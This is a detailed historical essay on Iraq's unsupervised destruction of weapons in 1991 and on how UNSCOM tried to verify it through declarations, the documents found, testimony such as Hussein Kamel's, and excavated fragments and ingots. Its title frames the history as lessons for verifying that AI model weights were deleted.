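# Iraq's unrecorded destruction of weapons in 1991 and its lessons for proving that AI model weights were deleted

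## What Iraq had to give up and what it destroyed in secret

In the summer of 1991, a few months after a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, Iraq secretly destroyed much of its arsenal of long-range missiles, chemical weapons and biological weapons. The cease-fire terms required it to destroy them under the supervision of United Nations inspectors. Iraq instead blew up missiles and warheads in the desert without the inspectors present, then buried the pieces or melted them down. It admitted to part of this in March 1992. By then the inspectors had little evidence except scrap metal, Iraq's changing official account and the recollections of the people who had carried out the destruction. From these they had to establish how much Iraq had destroyed and whether anything remained. They worked on this until 1998, and a second team resumed in 2002, but neither team could settle the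 question.

After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team, searched the country for banned weapons and found no retained stocks. According to *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (Arms Control Today, 2004), Charles Duelfer, the CIA's special adviser to the group, told a Senate committee in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war. The exceptions were occasional finds of chemical munitions from before 1991. Iraq's main claim, that the stockpiles no longer existed, was therefore true in substance. But Iraq had made it very hard to prove by destroying the weapons on its own, without the international supervision that the rules required, which is usually called unilateral destruction.

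### The terms of the cease-fire

The UN Security Council set out those rules in *Resolution 687 (1991)* on 3 April 1991. Iraq had to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless, under international supervision" of all its chemical and biological weapons, along with the stocks of agent (the poison, germ or toxin itself), the components, and the laboratories and factories that developed and made them. The same applied to every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres, its major parts, and the plants that made or repaired it. This included the Soviet-designed Scud-B, with a range of about 300 kilometres, and the Al Hussein, an Iraqi modification of the Scud with a range of about 650 kilometres. A separate paragraph of the resolution dealt with nuclear weapons. Iraq accepted the resolution on 6 April.

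UNSCOM, the inspection body that the resolution created, later described the procedure as having three steps, in a report that Security Council members received with the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). Iraq would disclose everything, inspectors would verify the disclosure, and the forbidden items would be destroyed under international supervision. Iraq had fifteen days to submit a declaration of the locations, amounts and types of all these items. Inspectors could then visit the sites on the list and any others they chose. Iraq was to hand its chemical and biological items over to UNSCOM and destroy its missiles itself while UNSCOM watched. The Council expected all this to go quickly. The resolution allowed 45 days to draw up a plan and, after the Council approved it, 45 more to carry it out.

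The order of the steps matters because inspectors who check the list against the missiles, then watch a crew destroy them, know how many there were. If the owner skips to the third step and does it alone, the inspectors have to work out the number from debris.

Iraq's income from exports, mainly oil, also depended on disarmament. Under paragraph 22, the ban on imports from Iraq would lapse only when the Council agreed that Iraq had completed everything in the weapons paragraphs. One unresolved item could in principle delay the whole decision. Iraq therefore had a strong reason to finish the work and, if it meant to keep something, an equally strong reason to hide it well.

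### Who inspected what

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq's missile, chemical and biological programmes from 1991 to 1998 and reported to the Security Council. Its first executive chairman was Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat. He had taken part in negotiations on a treaty banning chemical weapons, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of its part in the 2003 war.

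UNSCOM had no working model to copy. UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes in the Chemical, Biological and Missile Areas* (2007) explains that in 1991 no international system of on-site inspection existed in any of UNSCOM's three fields. The treaty banning biological weapons had no provision for inspections, diplomats were still negotiating the chemical weapons treaty, and nothing comparable existed for missiles. UNSCOM's headquarters began with no more than a dozen officers and experts, and governments lent most of the inspectors. But its legal powers were broad. An exchange of letters with Iraq in May 1991 gave inspectors the right to arrive without notice, go anywhere, copy records, interview people, take samples and photograph from the air.

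The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already inspected civilian nuclear sites in Iraq and elsewhere, handled the nuclear programme with UNSCOM's help. The United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced UNSCOM in 1999 and took over its three fields. UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq only from November 2002 to March 2003.

### A declaration that was correct and incomplete

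Iraq submitted its first declaration on 18 April 1991. According to the summary in a United Nations chronology of UNSCOM's work, Iraq declared some chemical weapons and materials and 53 long-range missiles, and said it had no biological weapons programme. Iraq revised the chemical and missile parts within weeks. UNSCOM's later reports count only operational missiles, which probably explains why they give the number declared as 48 rather than 53.

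A declaration is *correct* if everything it lists is as stated, and *complete* if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a wine merchant who owes duty on his stock declares forty bottles in his cellar, and a customs officer counts forty there. The declaration is correct, but if the merchant has another sixty bottles in his brother's garage, it is incomplete, and the officer cannot discover this by counting the bottles in the cellar.

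Iraq's missile declaration was of this kind. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of the 48 declared missiles in early July 1991 and could confirm their number. The declared sites held no trace of the 85 others. To judge whether a declaration is complete, inspectors need a baseline, which is an independent estimate of the total that existed at the start. UNSCOM eventually had one for imported missiles, because the supplier provided delivery data and engine serial numbers, but it never had one for biological weapons. Inspectors use an account called a material balance to compare what a state acquired with what it used, destroyed or still held. UNSCOM wrote in the United Nations letter of 1999 that it had "no firm basis for either side" of the balance for biology.

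### Hiding, destroying and admitting

Iraq's omissions in April 1991 were deliberate. According to UNSCOM, the Iraqi presidency collected reports that spring on the weapons the army still had, and a high-level committee that included Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz decided to give the inspectors only some of these weapons. Iraq would surrender mainly its least modern weapons and keep production equipment and the technical documents needed to revive the programmes. It would hide its biological weapons programme entirely, and would conceal the scale of its work on the nerve agent VX, the number and type of its chemical and biological warheads, and its attempts to build long-range missiles domestically.

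UNSCOM reconstructed this policy afterwards, partly from the false declarations. A progress report that UNSCOM received in August 1995 provides direct evidence for at least one site, al-Atheer, a centre for developing nuclear weapon devices. The report shows how staff there carried out the committee's April 1991 instructions to remove evidence, send documents to hiding places, alter the buildings, prepare cover stories and rehearse with mock inspections.

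The plan ran into trouble within weeks of the first inspections. Between 23 and 28 June 1991, inspectors tried to intercept Iraqi vehicles carrying calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium, and Iraqi personnel fired into the air to keep them back. The IAEA's inspectors still photographed nuclear equipment that Iraq had retained. In late June, presumably with this in mind, the committee decided to destroy some of the hidden material on its own and in secret. According to UNSCOM, it chose to do so in a way that would stop anyone from establishing exactly what, or how much, Iraq had destroyed.

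Iraq later gave a more innocent explanation. It said it had kept the missiles because it expected the war to resume, and had destroyed them once that danger passed. It presented the destruction as compliance with the resolution. UNSCOM regarded it as a means of concealment, because it removed the evidence of what Iraq had retained. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a state that blows up its missiles has given them up even if it also wants to hide something by doing so. But a wish to comply does not explain why Iraq destroyed them in secret, and it explains even less why Iraq held some items back.

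In early July 1991, UNSCOM watched the destruction of Iraq's declared missiles. Iraq began secretly destroying undeclared ones around the middle of the month, according to UNSCOM's 1999 report. UNSCOM's earlier report, the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996), gives late July instead. Whichever date is right, the secret destruction continued after that summer. Iraq maintained until August 1997 that it had destroyed all the launchers in July 1991, then conceded that it had not destroyed five of the imported ones until October 1991. At least three missiles also remained after the summer, according to an account published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008).

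Some equipment never reached the destruction sites. In July 1991 Izzadine al-Majid, a major in the Special Republican Guard, received orders to take in a shipment of production equipment and critical components for the home-built missile programme. Others had diverted the shipment from the secret destruction. He hid it at a private villa in Abu Ghraib, a suburb west of Baghdad, until the Guard moved it elsewhere in March 1992. Iraq had not declared any of this equipment, and UNSCOM learned of it from the major and other participants. Iraq also removed 197 pieces of glass production equipment from its main chemical weapons plant before the inspectors arrived in 1991, and moved them around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996.

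By the end of 1991 UNSCOM had finished destroying the missile weapons and materials that Iraq had chosen to declare at the outset, and had concluded that there must be more. Iraq gave way on 19 March 1992, after UNSCOM had indicated that it had evidence of retained weapons. It now disclosed what UNSCOM called the greater part of its operational missile force: 85 missiles, more than 130 conventional and chemical warheads and eight mobile launchers, along with undeclared chemical weapons. Most of this, it said, it had already destroyed the previous summer. (The UN chronology has 89 missiles at this point, again slightly above the count of operational ones.)

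Iraq told the Security Council in a letter of November 1997 that the destruction had gone "entirely unrecorded" because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". The claim that it was entirely unrecorded was not quite accurate, since in late 1995 Iraq had given UNSCOM an inventory of the missiles it had destroyed. The explanation is also odd, because three months before the destruction Iraq had accepted a resolution that made supervision a condition of the cease-fire.

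Iraq's admission of March 1992 did not mention biological weapons, but its figures counted some biological warheads as chemical. In April 1992 Iraq showed inspectors what it said were the remains of 45 chemical warheads, but 25 of them had been biological. Iraq had told the first biological inspection team in August 1991 that it had done research "for defensive military purposes", and it made much the same claim in a formal disclosure in May 1992. It did not acknowledge an offensive biological programme until July 1995, or the weapons themselves until August 1995.

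### How much Iraq had held back

The main totals, as UNSCOM came to know them, are these. "Special" warheads are those made or bought for a chemical or biological filling.

| | Declared in 1991 | Retained in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Special warheads | 30 | 45 |
| Biological weapons | None | All |

Iraq thus kept back about 64 per cent of its 133 operational missiles and 60 per cent of its 75 special warheads. The missile total matches the import record. Iraq had bought 819 missiles of this class and, by its own figures, had used 686 in two wars, training and tests, which leaves 133.

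The other figures are less reliable because both columns depend on what Iraq eventually said it had made, and UNSCOM warned in 1999 that it had not verified the declared totals in all cases. The biological row is the least reliable. Iraq eventually said that it had filled 25 missile warheads and 157 aerial bombs with biological agents and destroyed them all in 1991. UNSCOM found no evidence to confirm that there were 25 warheads, or any higher or lower number, and Iraq admitted that it had guessed how many weapons held each agent.

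Declared chemical weapons, by contrast, were destroyed largely as the resolution intended. Between June 1992 and May 1994, a UN destruction group worked at Muthanna, Iraq's principal chemical weapons plant, using a hydrolysis unit and an incinerator that UNSCOM designed and Iraq built. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 480,000 litres of chemical agent and 28,000 munitions, including some dangerous munitions that inspectors had blown up where they lay. It could vouch for these totals itself, whereas for anything Iraq had destroyed alone it had to start from Iraq's account.

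### Chronology, 1991 to 2004

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 April 1991 | The Security Council adopts resolution 687; Iraq accepts it three days later |
| 18 April 1991 | Iraq submits its first declaration, which leaves out most of its missiles and all its biological weapons |
| 9 June 1991 | UNSCOM begins its first chemical weapons inspection |
| Late June 1991 | Iraqi personnel fire warning shots near inspectors; Iraq decides to destroy hidden weapons in secret |
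| July 1991 | UNSCOM supervises the destruction of 48 missiles; Iraq begins its unilateral destruction |
| October 1991 | Iraq destroys five launchers that it will date to July until 1997 |
| 19 March 1992 | Iraq admits to having hidden and destroyed missiles and chemical weapons |
| July and August 1995 | Iraq admits first to an offensive biological programme, then to biological weapons |
| 1998 | UNSCOM's inspectors leave Iraq |
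| 1999 | UNMOVIC replaces UNSCOM |
| November 2002 | Inspections resume |
| March 2003 | Inspections end and US-led forces invade |
| October 2004 | Duelfer tells the US Senate that the stocks "do not exist" |

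## Iraq's declarations, documents and witnesses

Iraq sent its letter about the "entirely unrecorded" destruction on 17 November 1997. Four days earlier, according to the Acronym Institute, it had expelled UNSCOM's American staff. Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekéus as executive chairman, had responded by withdrawing all the inspection teams. Iraq wrote that it had kept no written or visual records. If so, its account of 1991 rested on its own declarations and the memories of witnesses, and inspectors had already found both unreliable.

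### Records that turned up late

Iraq's missile inventory of late 1995 contradicts the letter only if someone compiled the inventory in 1991. If officials compiled it later, it was another declaration in the form of a list. A storekeeper who noted what left his depot in July 1991, not expecting foreigners to read the note, would have had little reason to falsify it. But a list supplied four years later by the government whose account it supports adds almost nothing to that account unless inspectors can check it against something the government does not control.

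The inspectors had the supplier's engine numbers for the imported missiles, but the inventory also mentioned seven missiles made in Iraq that the army had held in 1991. This entry was awkward for Iraq because it suggested that home-built missiles had reached the troops. A forger would probably have left it out. Iraq said that the seven missiles had been for training. UNSCOM found no remains of them, and its members made them a priority at an emergency session in November 1997.

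According to the UNSCOM briefing published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq presented another document as evidence that 15 special warheads had arrived at a place called Nibai at ten in the evening on 8 July 1991, and that a crew had destroyed them there the next day. UNSCOM's aerial photograph of 9 July shows neither warheads nor any destruction at the site. In the same briefing, UNSCOM acknowledged that some of Iraq's other accounts had proved correct. UNSCOM also asked for an inventory of the more than 500 tonnes of missile propellant that Iraq said it had destroyed, but had not received one by January 1999.

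In the United Nations letter of that month, UNSCOM complained that Iraq had repeatedly declared documents lost or destroyed, and that this had often turned out to be false. Inspectors sometimes found the papers they had asked for, and sometimes Iraq changed its position and produced them. In July 1998 a chief inspector found a document on the use of chemical munitions, but Iraqi officials took it back and kept it. Even when a document was genuine and helpful, disclosing it late showed that an earlier denial had been untrue and made the next denial harder to believe. If Iraq really had lost a file, saying so would have sounded no different from its earlier lies.

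### Declarations up to August 1995

In August 1991 the Security Council demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" of Iraq's forbidden programmes. Iraq gave that title to a long series of declarations, and UNSCOM judged none of them complete. Iraq's position on biological weapons changed as follows.

| Date | Iraq's account | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| May 1992 | Defensive research only | Iraq kept to it for three years |
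| March 1995 | Defensive research by ten people, 1985 to 1990 | UNSCOM saw no point in starting to verify it |
| 1 July 1995 (oral) | An offensive programme that produced two agents but filled no weapons | UNSCOM asked for a full written version |
| 4 August 1995 | The same, in writing | Iraq withdrew it on 17 August |
| 17 August 1995 (oral) | 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with agent | Iraq promised a new declaration |
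| September 1997 | A revised written version | UNSCOM and an international panel rejected it |

The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), which conveyed UNSCOM's October report to the Council, describes how the version of 4 August came about. In July, UNSCOM's experts had gone through a draft with Iraqi officials and noticed that it left out whatever would have shown that Iraq had filled weapons or that the programme had military connections. They also suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, to explain away a quantity that UNSCOM knew to be missing. They strongly advised Iraq not to submit the draft.

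Iraq submitted the declaration anyway. UNSCOM began to verify it and still considered it a breakthrough, because Iraq now admitted in writing that the programme had been offensive. Even a false declaration had some use, because inspectors could compare it with what they knew and see which facts Iraq was protecting. But they could not learn from it how much Iraq had made or destroyed.

### August 1995

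Iraq had tied its admissions on biology to relief from sanctions. In late May 1995 Tariq Aziz told Ekéus that Iraq would address the biological issue if UNSCOM stated that the chemical and missile files were closed and the IAEA closed the nuclear one. Ekéus reported to the Council in June that UNSCOM had achieved most of what the resolution required on chemical weapons and missiles. This apparently satisfied Iraq, which then made its oral admission on 1 July. But on 17 July Saddam Hussein threatened to stop cooperating unless the Council moved towards lifting sanctions. A few days later his foreign minister set a deadline of 31 August, which Ekéus passed on to the Council on 10 August.

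By then Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, was in Jordan, having left Baghdad on 7 August and reached Amman the next day. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, he had been responsible for developing and manufacturing the forbidden weapons as head of the Military Industrialisation Corporation. The Iraqi government presumably expected him to talk. On 13 August the oil minister, General Amer Rashid, wrote to invite Ekéus back, saying the government had discovered that Kamel had ordered technical staff to hide important information from the inspectors, and from Aziz and Amer as well. Aziz dropped the deadline a day later.

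On 17 August Iraq told Ekéus to disregard the declaration it had given him on 4 August and described a far larger programme. The agents it declared now included at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax. UNSCOM warned the Council that it could not vouch for the new account, which also rested only on Iraq's word.

Ekéus, who was due to leave on 20 August, complained publicly that Iraq had given him significant new information but no documents to check it against. Shortly afterwards, General Amer asked him to stop on his way to the airfield at the Haidar Farm near Baghdad, which Amer said had belonged to Hussein Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, Ekéus's team found boxes of papers, microfiches, computer diskettes, videotapes and photographs, along with some prohibited hardware. The papers came to well over half a million pages, mostly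 about the nuclear programme.

Few people outside the Iraqi government believed that a disgraced general had hidden all this by himself. The Independent reported that the inspectors thought the material surprisingly clean for something stored on a chicken farm. Iraq soon gave a different account of where it had come from. It said that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had told the directors of the weapons sites to pack their important documents quickly, and that representatives of the special security organisations had collected them. The directors understood "important" to mean documents on production technology. Until then Iraq had maintained that it had ordered all documents on these programmes destroyed in 1991, though UNSCOM had never been able to obtain evidence of such an order or learn its date.

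Iraq saved the instructions for making the weapons in the same summer that it blew them up. According to its officials, it did this without written orders or receipts. That makes Iraq's 1997 letter a little less absurd, because a government that moved its most valuable papers without keeping records might well have destroyed missiles in the same way. But the officials who gave this account had an interest in there being no records.

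The boxes were also limited as evidence because Iraq had chosen what went into them. They held material from the sites but nothing from the headquarters of the Military Industrialisation Corporation or the archives of the Ministry of Defence, which senior Iraqis described as intact and detailed. The biological papers seemed to UNSCOM to be a fraction of what the programme must have generated, and they omitted studies that Iraqi scientists had described. The documents could still prove that Iraq had done something it denied. When UNSCOM's chemical team confronted Iraq with them, it admitted to a much larger programme for the nerve agent VX. But a selection made by Iraq could not prove that nothing else existed. The people who packed the boxes wanted to preserve production know-how, so they had little reason to include records of destruction.

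### Hussein Kamel's testimony

Ekéus, Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM met the general in Amman on the evening of 22 August. They talked for about three hours through an interpreter from the Jordanian court. Smidovich took the notes, which survive as UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* (1995).

Kamel was emphatic that he had ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons, that no missiles were left and that "nothing remained" of the biological weapons. He was much less clear about when this had happened. Smidovich asked whether Iraq had destroyed the biological weapons before or after inspections began, and Kamel said after. When Smidovich remarked that inspectors could find no traces, Kamel said the weapons had been destroyed before they came. A moment later he said it was in the month they arrived, and added that he could not remember the details. He gave no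 quantities, though he confirmed that there had been 25 biological warheads after Ekéus suggested the number.

The main reason to believe Kamel is that he had nothing obvious to gain by saying this. He said he hoped to bring down Saddam, and reporting hidden stockpiles would have served that aim better. He also volunteered that Iraq had kept blueprints and moulds for missiles, nuclear information on computer disks, and two Russian-made launchers held by the Special Guards. When asked why Iraq would keep launchers without missiles, he said they were a first step towards resuming production.

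There were also good reasons to be cautious about what Kamel said. He was probably wrong or out of date about the launchers, since UNSCOM identified the remains of all ten imported combat launchers in August 1997. He said that Iraq had never flight-tested chemical or biological warheads, then said there might have been a chemical test he had forgotten. Iraq admitted to three within six weeks. In *Inside Saddam's Brutal Regime*, an interview that Time magazine published the following month, Fischer judged that Kamel was "almost certainly dissembling" when he denied having met CIA officials.

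Kamel's statement that everything was gone gave UNSCOM nothing to count, and how much he could have known matters more than his honesty. He told Zifferero that workers digging at a new site had recently come across buried nuclear equipment that he had not known existed. If the head of the weapons industry could be unaware of that, his statement was good evidence of what he had ordered but weaker evidence of what every unit had done.

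Zifferero also showed Kamel a page, faxed to the inspectors in April 1995, that purported to come from a letter to Kamel about the nuclear programme. Kamel called it a forgery, as Zifferero had already concluded. Inspectors therefore had to allow for documents forged to incriminate Iraq as well as documents Iraq had withheld.

Later governments used Kamel's defection selectively. The American news programme Democracy Now! reported that President Bush cited him in a televised address on 7 October 2002, and that Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, did so at the Security Council on 5 February 2003, both to argue that Iraq was dangerous. John Barry of Newsweek then obtained the notes of the Amman interview and reported that Kamel had also said Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons after the 1991 war. The defection did show that Iraq had lied about its programmes for four years,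 but anyone who relied on that fact should also have told their audience that Kamel said the weapons no longer existed. For the reasons above, his word could not have settled the matter. It was still the best testimony available from anyone so senior, and he was right that the weapons had been destroyed.

### Why UNSCOM withdrew its favourable conclusions

In June 1995, Ekéus reported that the missile and chemical work was largely done, but by the end of the summer that assessment no longer held. UNSCOM later explained that it had generally reached its favourable conclusions by taking Iraq's declarations at face value. After August it could no longer do this, even for items on which nothing new had come to light.

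In 1992 Iraq declared that it had secretly destroyed 89 missiles. UNSCOM reported in October 1995 that the true figure was 83, and that Iraq had inflated it to conceal undeclared tests and its attempts to build its own missiles. Iraq had to account for the missiles it had used in secret tests, and it could list them as destroyed because no outsider had watched the destruction. In its inventory of late 1995, Iraq gave a third figure, 85 imported missiles. The differences are small, but they showed that Iraq had used its claims of destruction to hide other activities, and UNSCOM concluded that it would have to recheck every such claim.

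Iraq's account of VX changed more. In 1991 it had declared only laboratory research. In October 1995 UNSCOM wrote that the new information invalidated the chemical material balance of that March and that it could not rule out hidden stocks of VX. According to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005), Iraq declared in 1996 that it had produced 3.9 tonnes of VX and 60 tonnes of its key precursors, the chemicals used to make it, and had destroyed all of this on its own in 1991. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq did not admit until May 1997 that it had used some of its surviving equipment to make VX.

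Nothing in this sequence shows that Iraq still had the weapons, but it made Iraq's statements less credible. UNSCOM now asked for physical material or documents that it could verify, and it began to investigate the secret destruction and the concealment as subjects in their own right. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* later described this as a move from verifying declarations to investigation and forensic analysis. It also acknowledged that Iraq's early falsehoods had made it "almost impossible" for Iraq to remove the suspicion that more remained undisclosed.

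Before mid-August 1995, Iraq mostly admitted things only when it could tell that UNSCOM already had evidence of them. This taught the inspectors to treat silence as a sign that something was missing. Iraq complained that the inspectors would ask for more whatever it did, and it had a point, since its admissions of 1995 led UNSCOM to demand new declarations in all three fields.

Iraq's later declarations did not restore its credibility, although the missile declaration came closest. UNSCOM refused to accept the November 1995 version as complete, then worked from a June 1996 version and Iraq's many corrections to it. The biological declaration of September 1997 fared much worse. Butler (1997) reported in *Letter dated 22 November 1997 from the Executive Chairman* that UNSCOM's members considered it substantially the same as versions they had already found unacceptable, and that no verifiable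 evidence supported it. An international panel of experts agreed. Iraq protested to the Council in *Letter dated 24 November 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (United Nations, 1997) that Butler had misstated the progress made in all three fields. In January 1999, UNSCOM reported that it and outside experts had found Iraq's biological declarations since August 1995 incomplete and inadequate.

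Experts who reject such a declaration can say that it is incomplete, but not why. Iraq might have been hiding weapons or protecting people, or it might have had no better information about what its staff had poured away in 1991. The directive of June and July 1991 on what to destroy and what to keep would have helped more than another declaration. UNSCOM asked for it in the *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks* of 1998, and for the reports on how units had carried it out. It was still pressing for documents that November, when Butler wrote to Aziz on three consecutive days.

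### Interviews

Witnesses might have filled the gaps in the documents, but UNSCOM could seldom tell whether they were recalling events or repeating what they had been told to say. In talks in August 1998, UNSCOM reminded Aziz that, by his own account, he had ordered the denial of the biological programme. Iraq also coached the people UNSCOM interviewed about the missile launchers, and for six years they supported a false date for the launchers' destruction. In September 1997, after Iraq had given up that date, UNSCOM asked why the army had needed the missile equipment it had hidden. Aziz ordered the Iraqi experts, in Butler's presence, not to discuss the matter.

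The testimony about biological weapons was vague and inconsistent. Iraq said the order to destroy them was given orally in May or June 1991, but no Iraqi representative seemed able to recall when the order was given or when the destruction took place. In late August 1995, Iraqis showed an UNSCOM team a place where they said a crew had destroyed the warheads. Iraq later changed its story and could not identify the location with any certainty.

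Honest witnesses forget dates after four years, particularly if they wrote nothing down, and will contradict one another. The launcher witnesses had agreed for six years because Iraq had prepared them. An inspector therefore could not judge a story by whether the witnesses agreed, and needed outside evidence, such as a photograph or a piece of metal, to check it against.

In early 2003 Iraq gave UNMOVIC the names of many people who had taken part in the destruction of 1991. In *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7*, UNMOVIC's chairman Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, argued that if Iraq knew in such detail who had taken part, surely it must also have records of the quantities. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Officials can compile a list of names years later by asking the units involved who was there, and each person listed can confirm it,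 but they can't reconstruct a count of burnt-out shells or drained containers that way if no one made it at the time.

The list did give UNMOVIC people to question, but the interview conditions were then disputed. Blix wanted private interviews, without government minders or a tape recorder. By 7 March UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for a private interview and ten had accepted on its terms, seven of them in the previous week. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Council that the Iraqis his inspectors approached had at first insisted on taping the conversation and keeping the tape. A tape can protect a witness if the authorities accuse them of having said too much, but a witness who knows that the authorities may listen to it will also say less.

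The number of private interviews rose slowly over the next few days. The IAEA (2003) reported in a joint statement with UNMOVIC that nine had taken place since 28 February and that five others had fallen through because of a condition set by the witness. Most recently, a chemical researcher had refused to be interviewed without a recording. UN News' *3 more Iraqi missiles destroyed under UN supervision* reported that the tenth interview was with a man who had helped to destroy chemical precursors in 1991. Blix doubted that anyone could rule out pressure on witnesses inside Iraq and intended to request interviews abroad. He told the Council that resolving the main remaining questions would take months, but inspections ended before the end of March.

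## Fragments, melted metal, soil samples and aerial photographs

Witnesses could not settle how much Iraq had destroyed in 1991, so UNSCOM also looked for what remained of the weapons. How Iraq had destroyed the weapons largely determined what UNSCOM could prove from the remains. When a crew blows up a missile warhead and buries the pieces, inspectors can dig them up years later and match them to a known design. If the crew melts the warhead in a foundry, inspectors find a block of metal that may also contain other things. A chemical poured on the ground can leave traces for years, but inspectors cannot tell from them whether the crew emptied one drum or fifty.

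Remains can also be misleading. In the briefing published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, UNSCOM accused Iraq of planting, moving and removing pieces of destroyed weapons at some sites, even after it admitted in March 1992 to the secret destruction. Inspectors therefore had to work out both what each fragment came from and how it had got there.

### Explosion and burial

UNSCOM had the most success accounting for the missiles that Iraq had blown up. Its laboratory analysis of engine parts dug up in 1996 and 1997 identified 83 of the 85 imported missiles that Iraq had secretly destroyed. Work on the warheads began in August 1997. By June 1998, according to UNSCOM (1999), inspectors had surveyed and excavated every site where Iraq said there might be warhead remains, and they presumed that they had collected everything there was to find.

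Iraq said it had destroyed 45 special warheads on its own, and the inspectors identified between 43 and 45 of them. The pieces they found included steel containers for the agent, which a conventional warhead would not have. UNSCOM gave a range, presumably because it could not assign every fragment to a particular warhead.

The conventional warheads, which Iraq had also blown up, were harder to account for. UNSCOM could account for 83 of the 107 imported ones, including 15 destroyed under its supervision. It counted the warheads made in Iraq by the imported metal rings built into their structure, and accounted for 170 to 180 of the 196 to 200 declared. Inspectors found no remains of about 50 conventional warheads, half of them imported, that Iraq said it had destroyed, and Iraq had no definite explanation. A conventional warhead is not much of a threat by itself, but UNSCOM cared about the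 missing ones because a state that keeps warheads may also have kept missiles to put them on.

The excavations were good evidence that Iraq had destroyed about as many special warheads as it claimed, but they could not show that its declaration was complete. A team of international experts who met Iraqi officials in Baghdad in February 1998 concluded that production and acquisition records would be the best way to establish the total, but Iraq supplied none.

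UNSCOM also wanted to know where the warheads had been hidden before the crews blew them up. If inspectors knew what each hiding place had held, they could check whether all of it had gone to the destruction site. Iraq never gave the true hiding places of at least half of the special warheads. In December 1998 it pointed out some new pits, but UNSCOM could not confirm those either.

### Melted munitions

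Melting affected the count of chemical and biological munitions far more. Iraq declared that it had destroyed 29,662 of these on its own, mostly empty rockets. UNSCOM's findings were as follows.

| Type | Declared | What Iraq showed or inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| 122 mm rockets, empty | 26,500 | Remains of 11,500 blown up; ingots said to come from 15,000 |
| 250-gauge aerial bombs, empty | 2,000 | Remains of 1,400; ingots said to come from 600 |
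| R-400 aerial bombs, with components of the nerve agent sarin | 527 | Remains consistent with the number |
| R-400 aerial bombs, empty | 308 | No evidence; Iraq said it had melted them |
| R-400 aerial bombs, biological | 157 | Remains of up to 60 |
| 250-gauge aerial bombs, with the riot control agent CS | 125 | Remains consistent with the number |
| Special missile warheads | 45 | Remains of 43 to 45 |

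UNSCOM accepted that Iraq had destroyed about 13,660 of these munitions. It could not account for about 15,900 others, all of which Iraq had melted (15,000 rockets, 600 bombs and 308 empty R-400s). About 100 biological bombs also remained unresolved. Apart from the biological bombs, UNSCOM accepted the destruction of all the munitions Iraq had blown up.

However, UNSCOM had not counted all 13,660. It saw the remains of the 11,500 demolished rockets, but the explosions had left them too damaged to count. It accepted them on several grounds taken together, including the physical evidence and Iraq's documents. The ingots could not be used to count rockets either, but while the demolished remains were still recognizable as rockets, the ingots could have been made from other scrap, and UNSCOM judged them inadequate for proper verification.

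The gap of 15,900 munitions was less dangerous than it sounds, because by Iraq's account every munition it melted was empty. The 854 filled munitions in the total were all of types that Iraq said it had blown up. UNSCOM still could not ignore the missing casings, because a state with chemical agent could fill them.

### The engine parts

Iraq's attempt to build missile engines shows how little evidence melting leaves for inspectors. Iraq had imported many engine components and made others. In March 1992 it told UNSCOM that it had secretly destroyed practically all of them between July and November 1991, blowing some up in the desert and melting others in foundries.

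UNSCOM dug at the sites and found far fewer parts than Iraq had listed. Iraq then said it had dug most of the missing parts back up in April or May 1992 and melted those as well. UNSCOM looked for the ingots, but these did not account for the parts either, and Iraq now said it had dumped the missing items in various rivers. In July 1998 inspectors searched the rivers and recovered 300 to 400 kilograms of the two tonnes Iraq had declared.

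Iraq's changing accounts were partly true, since there were parts in the rivers. Staff who had moved the same material two or three times without proper records might also have given several accounts without meaning to deceive anyone. But Iraq gave each new account only after UNSCOM had spent time and effort disproving the previous one, and each time the inspectors had to search a place where there was less to find.

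By this stage UNSCOM had given up counting individual parts and was comparing weights. Iraq put the total at about 108 tonnes, including tools and dies (the shaped blocks used to form metal parts). The biggest item was 77 tonnes of melted metal, for which Iraq produced 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes. The extra 12 tonnes showed that the ingots contained something besides engine parts, and the same foundries had been melting other things at the same time. Only 24 of the 91 ingots showed any evidence of engine parts.

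The most important components were the hardest to find. Iraq could not make turbo-pumps, which force fuel into the engine. It said it had melted about 30 imported pumps, but the ingots contained evidence of only three. Iraq also said it had made some 80 combustion chamber and nozzle assemblies and melted practically all of them, but UNSCOM did not find the evidence it expected in the ingots. Comparing weights could not make up for this, because it could not distinguish pumps from an equal weight of machine tools.

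The explosions also left an incomplete record, because the evidence survives only if people leave the pieces alone. Iraq said it had blown up 35 tonnes of parts at a site called Al Alam. UNSCOM recovered 11 tonnes there in 1997 and checked another 2.2 tonnes that Iraq collected by itself in 1998. Iraq said it had dug up and melted 15 tonnes. It also said that local residents had taken six, but it had no evidence of this.

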